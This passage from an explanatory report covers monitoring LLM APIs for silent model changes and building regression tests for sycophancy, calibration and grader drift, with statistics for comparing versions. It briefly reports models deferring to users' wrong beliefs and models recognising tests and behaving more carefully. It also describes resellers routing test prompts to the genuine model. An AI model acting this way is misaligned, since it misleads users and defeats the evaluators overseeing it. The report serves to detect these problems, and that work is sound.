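| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates of change also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year.

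The researchers call these changes "suspected" because they could not confirm them. They wrote to several providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

For the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the endpoints and the rule for counting a change differed. These endpoints were cheaper than GPT-4.1, and checking one hourly would have cost an average of 52 cents a year.

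Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls the redirect silent even though Together had announced it. The description is fair from the customer's side, because software that requested the old model kept getting answers, and someone had to read the changelog to learn that they came from a different model. Two more of the eight changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts. Together had redirected that model a few days earlier, so the other hosts may have made a similar swap.

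Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system, which detected Parasail's hardware switch, uses the same prompts for every endpoint. Each check requires 800 short requests, but the system doesn't have to search for new prompts when a model changes. It compares new answers with a fixed baseline and adds up the evidence over time. In trials on their own server, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

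A test in November 2025 tracked several companies' endpoints for the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one at nearly every check. An endpoint that seems to change every few hours is probably spreading requests across machines that are set up differently, so its customers face constant variation rather than a series of model updates.

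### Do pinned snapshots change silently?

The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 in March and June tested two snapshots that OpenAI had openly released as different versions. It is therefore not evidence for the claim, common among developers, that providers secretly alter even their dated snapshots.

For OpenAI's models, the monitoring data are evidence against the claim. Chauvin and colleagues tracked several OpenAI endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025, and saw no changes. If these endpoints had changed as often as the average one in the study, we would expect about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. But 6.9 endpoint-years of data can't rule out rare changes. If each endpoint changed once every two and a half years on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none. The strict rule could also have missed small changes.

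OpenAI has attached a code called system_fingerprint to some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending identical requests to six OpenAI model names. Replies from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 carried 129 different codes, the most common of which appeared only 10% of the time, and replies from the steadiest snapshot carried 37.

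OpenAI is unlikely to have been running 129 sets of weights under one name. The code can change with the hardware or the serving software, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what it covers. The two studies looked at the same snapshot in different months, but together they suggest that OpenAI moves requests among many configurations that give almost the same probabilities. Ristea and Mavroudis are right that a dated name doesn't guarantee that everything behind it stays the same, but their data don't show that the snapshot's answers changed. The lack of a guarantee still matters to an auditor who must certify one exact system.

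The date in the name of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3-0324 identifies the weights that its developer published, but the 34 changes suggest that customers shouldn't assume every outside host serves those exact weights. Customers who need them can download them and run them on their own machines, if they can afford to.

There is less evidence on Claude. In 2025, Anthropic promised on its *all models* page that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". Anthropic's interface didn't return log probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers that March, so the longer study couldn't cover Claude. The border-input study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but for only 23 days.

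Anthropic has since announced at least one change to the output served under some fixed model names. According to its *Release notes* for November 3, 2026, text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 now carries a watermark on certain platforms. Watermarks usually work by slightly shifting the choice of words, so a sensitive test might well flag these models as changed even if their weights are the same. The watermark may not affect the quality of their advice.

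### When the seller may be cheating

All these methods work best when the provider isn't trying to fool the tester. Some resellers have a motive to, because they can advertise an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", partly with model equality testing. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from those of OpenAI's own service on math and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as honest, since the test covers only the answers sampled.

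A tester has to compare a reseller with the official service, because comparing it with its own past doesn't help much. *KBF* (2026) points out that resellers change their suppliers and settings so often that a tester may never get a stable baseline.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work well either. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or whether someone had quantized them. They also found that a one-line system prompt could make models claim to be something else. The patterns in "random" numbers that users checked to identify GPT-6 Astra are a better clue, but *KBF* cites work in which researchers trained a cheaper model to imitate such signatures.

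A determined provider could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Repeated requests containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly. If results change on the secret prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the test.

Only the provider can prove whether the model has changed. It could run the model in a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which signs each answer together with a record of the weights and software that produced it. Any change to either would alter the record. This would be expensive at commercial scale, and it depends on the cooperation of the company being checked.

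### What an alarm can't tell the user

The pharmacist can use an alarm to answer only the first of her three questions. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming problems, the distance between two versions' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracy was. In one case the distance was large but both versions failed almost every problem, one with faulty code and the other with gibberish. The size of a change also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, because an update that fixes 20 wrong answers can move the probabilities as much as one that spoils 20 right ones. Chauvin and colleagues propose using their cheap test to decide when to run more expensive ones. An alarm would be a good reason for the pharmacist to put her 200 questions to the model again.

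An alarm doesn't show what caused the change, because new weights, a different chip and a rewritten system prompt can all shift the same probabilities. At Chutes, the tokens returned for one model changed while the probabilities stayed the same, so the company had probably altered only the software that turns the model's output into text.

A test of the first token can miss changes that appear later in the answer, so the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged. For example, if a provider made a model stop sooner at busy times, its first token could stay the same. Comparing each day only with the day before can also miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over several weeks. Control charts, which add up small shifts, are better at catching gradual changes.

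The newest models are also among the hardest to test. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 23% returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1, which made the method more expensive there. Border-input tracking requires a temperature close to zero, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature. It also requires access to the first token the model writes. Many recent models reason before they answer, and testers can't see that token if the service hides the reasoning. This stopped Chauvin and colleagues from testing two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon's service.

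The biggest gap for ordinary users is that these tools send requests to an endpoint, so they miss changes to the memory, tools, router and system prompt of an app such as ChatGPT. In July 2025, for example, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said and aligned itself with that. Willison reported that the company responded by changing the system prompt to demand independent analysis. This change could matter a great deal to someone asking Grok about politics, but a monitor that sent "x" to the bare model would not have detected it. Anthropic reports separate results for its own app, claude.ai, where the system prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints.

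Testers can get around this by typing their prompts into the app, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their conversations about delusions. A whole-answer test like the one Gao and colleagues designed would then take about 250 messages per sample. The tester would also need an account with memory switched off. Otherwise, the app might answer differently in June only because it had stored the questions from May.

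## How is a regression test for judgment built?

The pharmacist's 200 questions already make a simple behavioral regression test, a fixed set of prompts that she can run on the old and new versions to compare their behavior. But every question has a known answer, and she words them all neutrally. If an update made the model more likely to agree with her mistakes, its score on these questions might not change. To detect that, she needs other kinds of questions and a way of grading the answers that stays the same between runs.

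### Why ordinary software tests aren't enough

A programmer who changes a payroll program can check that it still deducts the same tax from the same salary. The tax rules define one correct figure and the program should produce it every time, so a single wrong figure means a bug.

Advice is harder to test. Two good answers to the same question may share almost no sentences, and the same version can answer differently on two attempts. No one has written down everything a good answer must contain. The pharmacist may not realize she expects a warning about pregnancy until an answer leaves it out.

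The tester has to look for particular faults instead of comparing texts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases, including past failures, and checking the answers for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals. Teams should rerun the set when the model changes and when they change the prompts, the search ranking or the documents that the model draws on.

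### Early evidence from GPT-3.5

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed how badly a simple pass-or-fail test would work. They asked five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to judge whether text was toxic, using 1,000 comments from a general commenting platform and 174 discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site. They tried four prompts on each dataset and treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, by more than five percentage points in 33.

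The same update could help one user and hurt another. When text-davinci-003 replaced text-davinci-002, average accuracy rose by about 12 points on the general comments and fell by about 17 points on the GitHub discussions.

The effect of the update also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two worked examples. Someone who tested the update with one of these prompts and worked with the other would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether accuracy had improved.

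Across all the comparisons, 10.9% of labels changed from right to wrong, which is called a negative flip. If each comment were its own test, nearly every update would fail, but an average over all the comments would hide too much. In the GitHub data, 90% of negative flips were on toxic discussions, which moderators rely on the model to catch and which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend setting a threshold for each "slice", or group of similar cases.

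Their accuracy figures for the general comments need careful reading because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A model that labeled every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model they tested. They report similar results with F1, which depends on how well a model finds the toxic comments.

### Writing the questions

The pharmacist should start by listing the judgments she relies on. She could go through a month of her conversations and note what she did with each answer. The test should include many questions about doses for patients with failing kidneys, because a mistake could kill someone, and many about the routine drug interactions she no longer looks up.

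The tester should choose the questions before she sees how the old version answers them. Suppose the old version gets each of 20 hard questions right half the time, and she keeps only the ten it got wrong on one run. The same version would get about five of those ten right on a second run. If she ran an updated version instead and it also got five right, she might credit the update with an improvement that was due to chance.

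Tests with known answers are a good start, but some useful tests don't require them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted several of these from software engineering in a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. In a directional test, the tester changes something that should move the answer in a known direction and checks that it does.

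The CheckList paper applied two kinds of test to commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada, changed the verdict of Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" to a message to an airline should never make the message more positive, but the program's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

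For the pharmacist, the questions might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Can a patient on warfarin take ibuprofen for back pain? | No warning about bleeding |
| Should decline | How much gentamicin should a 70 kg man get? | A dose, with no question about his kidneys |
| Answerable twin | The gentamicin question with all the facts she would need | A refusal to suggest a dose |
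| Reworded | The warfarin question as a worried patient might put it | Different advice |
| Directional | The answerable gentamicin question, but with worse kidney function | A higher daily dose |
| Wrong belief | The warfarin question, plus "I'm fairly sure ibuprofen is safe" | Agreement |
| Valid correction | She points out a real mistake and explains it | The model repeats the mistake |

The answerable twins keep a model from scoring well by refusing everything. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of questions that models should decline, uses the same safeguard. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts its unanswerable questions into six groups: those that lack a necessary fact, have no known answer, rest on a false premise, are matters of taste, could mean several things, or have answers that changed after the model's training. Leading models did almost perfectly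 on one set of questions that nobody can answer. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing, they recognized almost none of the cases they should have declined. An average over the whole collection would be of little use to a pharmacist, whose unanswerable questions are mostly missing details, like those in MediQ.

Whoever writes the test set should freeze it once it is finished. *Alteron* (2026), a testing tool for programs that classify text, stores each test set with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In its pilot, a new version of a program could do better overall and still fail more often on reworded inputs that should have gotten the same decision.

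### Pressure pairs

To test for sycophancy, the pharmacist asks each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong belief attached. If the model gets the second version wrong, it may have yielded to the pressure, or it may not have known the answer in the first place. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates these cases by recording whether the model was right without pressure and whether it kept its answer under pressure. A wrong answer counts as sycophancy only if the model answered the neutral version correctly.

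Suppose she tries this with 40 medicine questions, and the questions that each version gets wrong when she asks neutrally stay wrong under pressure:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right when she asks neutrally | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Gives way to her error | 4 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Still right under pressure | 32 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

A test with only neutral questions would put both versions at 90% and find no regression. Under pressure, accuracy is 80% for the old version and 55% for the new one. (The next section considers when such a difference is more than chance.)

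The effect on her depends on how often she is wrong. If she states a mistaken belief in ten of every 100 questions, she would get about 11 wrong answers from the old version and between 13 and 14 from the new one. The increase is small in number, but all the extra errors come when she is already mistaken and most needs correcting. A colleague who uses the advisor mainly to check his own conclusions would fare much worse.

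An update to a model's tone could plausibly make its answers less accurate while leaving its scores on general tests mostly unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The models' scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held up. But on factual and medical questions, their error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' when users asked neutrally, and 11 points higher when users stated a wrong belief. When the researchers trained three of the models to sound cold instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so further training alone doesn't explain the loss.

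Small changes in the wording of an objection can also affect how often a model gives way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, an earlier sycophancy test in which some objections named a specific answer and others only said the model was wrong. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper also found that moving the instruction on reply format from the objection to the original question made one model give way more often and another less often. The pharmacist should therefore use exactly the same wording for both versions, and try several wordings in case a difference appears with only one of them.

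She also needs controls, because models sometimes change their answers just because the conversation continued. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. Another model played the patient, who repeated a belief about the diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. In two control conditions, the patient only asked for clarification or expressed mild doubt. The researchers ran every conversation five times.

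On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and moved to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. The models changed their leading diagnosis more often for patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease than for most of those who named one. Much of the apparent deference to the patient's belief may therefore be a reaction to any disagreement.

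A model may also become vague without adopting the user's mistake. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts changes from correct to uncertain separately from changes from correct to incorrect. The pharmacist should do the same, since she might check her reference books after reading "it depends" but wouldn't after reading "yes, that's safe."

### When the user is right

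A test that only pressures a model with wrong beliefs would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its mind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested for this stubbornness by suggesting answers to several models. Half of the suggestions were correct, on questions that the model had first gotten wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Opus looks far less sycophantic by this measure, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

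These two models differ in size and are not successive versions, but an update could produce the same tradeoff. If the pharmacist tested only how the model responds to wrong beliefs, she would record an improvement and later find that the new version ignored a lab result she had pasted in. In the study, instructions against sycophancy similarly made models less willing to follow both users and trustworthy sources.

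### Running both versions

The pharmacist should test the advisor with the same app, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting she normally uses. If she uses ChatGPT, results from the developer endpoint may mislead her, as Kirgis and colleagues' results for GPT-4o showed. She should also turn memory off and start a new conversation for each question.

If a user wrote her instructions for the old version of the advisor, she could test the new version twice, once with those instructions and once with revised ones. The first run shows how the advisor would perform right after the update, and the second shows how much of any decline she could fix herself.

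Asking each question once isn't enough. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model gives in to the user on 20% of attempts, its most likely reply is still to hold firm. A tester who looks only at that reply would record no sycophancy, so Gupta's team took 20 samples of each reply. Five samples would be more realistic for the pharmacist, but testing 40 questions in two wordings on two versions would still produce 800 replies. She may have to run the full set through an endpoint and type a smaller selection into the app by hand.

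She should run the two versions on the same days, so that a temporary fault in the service doesn't count against only one of them. If the provider is about to retire the old version, she has to run it beforehand and save its full replies rather than just their scores, because she may want to grade them again later.

Finally, she should report the results by topic and by kind of question, since the total score can rise even if the answers about kidney doses get worse. Each group should have enough questions that its score doesn't change much by chance.

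### Grading the answers

Using an answer key is the cheapest and most consistent way to grade. It works well for multiple-choice questions and for doses, as long as the tester separates the answer from the formatting around it. The 2023 test of programs written by GPT-4 at first failed to do this.

Open-ended advice should be graded by an expert who doesn't know which version wrote each answer. If the pharmacist grades the answers herself, she should shuffle them and hide the version names, since she may already suspect that the update made things worse. It also helps to have a second expert grade some of the same answers. If two experienced pharmacists often disagree about what makes advice good, a small difference in grades between versions is weak evidence that the advice got better or worse.

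Grading by experts is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the grader, which needs precise instructions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, gives its grader the verified answer, the user's false claim and the reply. It tells the grader to ignore agreeable phrasing and judge whether the medical substance of the reply matches the false claim. Otherwise, a reply that began "You raise a good point" could count as giving in even if it went on to correct the user.

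### When the grader changes

A model grader can drift just as an advisor can. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang point out that replacing the grader can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Newer graders weren't reliably more accurate in their tests. Of the upgrades they compared, only one, between two very small Qwen models, brought a robust gain.

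Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of several AI graders by having them score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, contrary to developers' common assumption that newer models grade more harshly. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read a few of its reports might not have noticed the problem.

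The simplest remedy is to freeze the grader by pinning a snapshot or, better, by running a downloaded open-weight model on one's own machine. The tester should also record which grader scored each answer. In Keough's comparison of Gemini generations, the software could switch to a different grader when the first one's quota ran out, and it kept no record of which grader scored each answer. Keough searched the scores for signs of a switch and found none, but couldn't rule one out.

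A second safeguard is a fixed set of anchor answers, already scored by human experts, which the grader scores again at every run. Suppose the advisor's average score falls from 7.8 out of 10 in May to 7.2 in June, and the anchors' average falls from 7.5 to 6.9. The anchors have not changed, so the grader must have become stricter, by about enough to explain the advisor's whole drop.

A few anchors will usually miss a subtle change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a monitoring system in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the slightly stricter Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored for every five ordinary answers, the system detected the change of grader in all 60 runs on its main dataset. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored for every 20 answers, it did so in only four. When Li simulated a much harsher grader, the system with the smaller set of anchors wrongly attributed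 the change to the advisor in 48 of 60 runs.

Adding back whatever the anchors lost corrects the advisor's scores only if the grader has shifted equally on all answers. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction would fit. They suggest a check of about 200 gradings before anyone adopts a new grader. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, the tester shouldn't use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the tester should have it grade the old answers again or keep the old grader. A simple correction is enough only when the ranking has stayed the same. The pharmacist's saved replies are useful here because they let one grader score both versions' answers side by side.

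### Published tests for sycophancy, calibration and long conversations

Several recent test sets measure parts of reliability that the pharmacist would find hard to test alone. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests sycophancy with 500 scenarios in which a simulated user argues with the advisor over five messages and replies. The scenarios, simulated user and grader stay fixed, so only the advisor changes.

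In the 390 scenarios that target sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. Of the failures that the grader cited, 94% came after the first reply, which is a strong reason to test whole conversations. FIGS also measures whether the advisor responds properly to what users say about their feelings. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell to 3.1%, but its failures on this second measure rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, an increase that a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

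The FIGS grader agreed with human labels at 0.63 for sycophancy on fresh examples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed with one another at about 0.60, so the grader matches human labels roughly as well as another person would. The choice of scenarios is a bigger worry when comparing versions. The researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This probably makes that model look worse than it is, and its successor might seem to improve for the same reason as in the example of the pharmacist's ten hard questions.

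*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of 15 models by asking them 200 multiple-choice questions and having them state their confidence. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models and far worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence.

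The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can hide a rise in confident errors, which is the change that matters to the pharmacist. The new version in her first comparison gave 200 answers at 98% confidence, 20 of them wrong, for a score of about 0.096. If the old version stated 55% confidence on the 60 answers it was unsure of, it would score about 0.089. The scores are close because the new version got ten more questions right. Confident errors rose from three to 20, so she should count them separately.

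Testing only one wording of a question may also misrepresent a model's calibration. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several wordings of very hard questions and found stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Some replies gave no usable confidence figure. Dropping these replies may exclude the questions where the model is weakest.

For longer conversations, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second follow-up, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to 8.8, which a test of first questions alone would miss. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) uses 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns to test, among other things, whether a model still follows a condition that the user set much earlier. It fixed the answers and grading criteria before adding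 distracting material.

### Gaps, leaks and tests that models recognize

A fixed test can find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include. OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o looked good in April 2025 partly because none of them measured sycophancy. The pharmacist can cover more kinds of failure by turning every serious mistake she meets at work into a new question, and by adding a random sample of her recent questions to each run. She should ask both versions the new questions and keep the results separate from the frozen set's.

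Leaked questions are harder to deal with. If a provider trains a model on the test questions and their answers, its score rises even if its judgment hasn't improved. Suppose a new version has memorized the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and its accuracy on the other 80 has fallen from 80% to 75%. It will get 20 + 60 = 80 right, the same as an old version that was 80% accurate, so the results won't show the regression.

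Newer versions have usually had more chances to be trained on any given question. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of their research proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. This shows how an old test can become easier for reasons unrelated to judgment, though it doesn't prove that the developer trained Qwen 3.6 on the proposals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their questions private because of this risk, but anyone who tests a commercial model still has to send it the questions. The pharmacist can turn off the use of her conversations for training if the service allows it, and keep the answer key out of her prompts.

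She can also write new variants of some questions, with a different patient and a different dose but the same difficulty. If the new model version does much better on the originals than on the variants, and the old version doesn't, she should suspect that the originals leaked and rely on the variants.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave more carefully. Tidy exam questions with invented patients are easy to recognize as tests. The pharmacist's own questions, with their abbreviations and typing mistakes, are probably harder to spot, especially if she asks them during ordinary work. She can't be sure this is enough, so she should keep checking a random sample of the answers she gets in real use. If those are clearly worse than the test answers, she should trust the sample more than the test.

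## When is a drop in test score more than chance?

Suppose the pharmacist and colleagues at other hospitals pool their questions into a test set of 500, and both versions of the advisor answer each question once. The old version gets 430 right and the new one 415, so accuracy falls from 86% to 83%. The new version may be worse, or the drop may be due to chance.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
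|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 390 | 40 (negative flips) |
| **Old version wrong** | 25 (positive flips) | 45 |

### Comparing answers to the same questions

The simplest test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. It first works out the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference:

√(0.86 × 0.14/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

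The three-point drop is 1.31 standard errors. If the versions were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 19% of the time (p = 0.19), so the result is weak evidence of a real drop.

Both versions answered the same questions. If many of those questions happen to be hard, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. An unpaired test treats this shared variation as uncertainty about the difference, which makes a real drop harder to detect.

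McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, ignores the 435 questions on which the versions were both right or both wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, the 65 flips should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive ones, the test computes

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (40 − 25)²/65 = 3.46

Equally accurate versions would produce a value this large about 6% of the time. Pairing lowered the p-value from 0.19 to 0.06 without adding any questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this improvement "free" and recommends reporting the paired difference with its confidence interval. Here the 95% interval is from a drop of 6.1 points to a gain of 0.1.

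*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided test, which looks only for drops. This test moves the same result below the usual 5% threshold, because the chance of 40 or more heads in 65 fair coin tosses is about 4%. Either test is legitimate if the tester chooses it beforehand. Someone who picks the one-sided test only after seeing which way the scores moved will find a "significant" change in an unchanged model about 10% of the time.

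An exact coin-toss calculation also works for small tests, where the usual approximations can fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that standard error bars are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. But *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a two-sided exact test needs at least six flips to reach the 5% level, even when all go in the same direction. With 60 tasks, it would detect a true five-point improvement only about 8% of the time.

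The pharmacist's pressure test had just 40 questions, but the drop was large, from 32 right answers to 22. If those ten lost answers were the only flips, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.002. If there were 18 negative flips and eight positive ones, with the same totals, it is 0.08. She therefore needs to save the result for each question, because the two totals don't show how many answers flipped in each direction.

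The number of flips alone doesn't show that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model on about 25,000 questions, then reran it and tried different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. They also quantized the model in two ways. One method flipped 8.7% of scores with no detectable loss of accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

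### How many questions are enough?

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real drop of a given size. Testers often aim for 80% power at the 5% level. The number of questions they need is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*d*²

where *d* is the drop they want to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In a paired test with one answer per question, *v* is the share of questions that flip minus the square of the drop, here 0.13 − 0.03² ≈ 0.129. Detecting a three-point drop therefore takes about 1,130 questions. In an unpaired test *v* is about 0.262, and each version would need about 2,280 questions of its own.

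With only 500 questions, the pharmacists had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true three-point drop, though they could reliably detect a drop of about 4.5 points. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. To detect a drop of 1.5 points, they would need about 4,500.

Testers often have to choose the size of a test before they know how many answers will flip. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that *v* is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of the models. For the old version, this estimate is 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.12, which calls for about 1,050 questions, close to the right number.

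Standard sample-size calculators can lead a user to test too few questions. Kotawala (2026) shows in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that this happens with three common formulas or programs when the user takes the unpaired figure for one version and then reduces it to account for the correlation between versions. The result is half the number required, which in this example would be about 560 questions. Kotawala also checked 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, including all seven with a gap of two points or less, the test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the size observed.

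Testers can save money by dropping questions that never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping these cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 89% of the flips caused by one kind of quantization. This suits a provider that tests many small changes to one model. It is riskier for the pharmacist, because a new version might start failing on questions that the old one always answered correctly.

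### Asking each question several times

Some of the 65 flips are probably just random variation, which testers can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

*v* = *w* + *s*/*K*

Here *w* is how much the true gap between the versions varies from question to question, *s* is the combined random variation in the two versions' answers, and *K* is the number of times each version answers each question. Suppose a third of the 0.129 is *w* and the rest is *s*. If each version answers every question five times, *v* falls to 0.043 + 0.086/5 ≈ 0.060, and the pharmacists could detect a three-point drop with about 525 questions instead of 1,130.

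But they would have to collect about 5,250 replies, more than twice as many as with 1,130 questions asked once. Repetition makes sense when good questions are scarce and replies are cheap, which is often true of expert advice. They would still need about 375 questions, however many times they asked each one, because averaging the replies can't reduce *w*.

Averaging several answers per question can help a lot on a test as small as the pharmacist's. In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that when comparing two models, random variation in answers to the same question usually exceeds the variation between questions, so averaging often helps.

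A tester must average the five scores for each question before running the statistical test. Treating the scores as if they came from 2,500 separate questions would make the result look far more certain than it is. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being tested.

### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far assume the questions are independent. Suppose instead the 500 questions describe 100 patients, with five questions about each. If the new version makes a mistake about one patient's kidney disease, it may get all five questions about that patient wrong, and those five errors are more like one piece of evidence than five.

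Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. If *m* is 5 and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 500 questions give about as much information as 280 independent ones. Dividing McNemar's statistic by the design effect lowers it from 3.46 to about 1.92 and raises the p-value from 0.06 to about 0.17.

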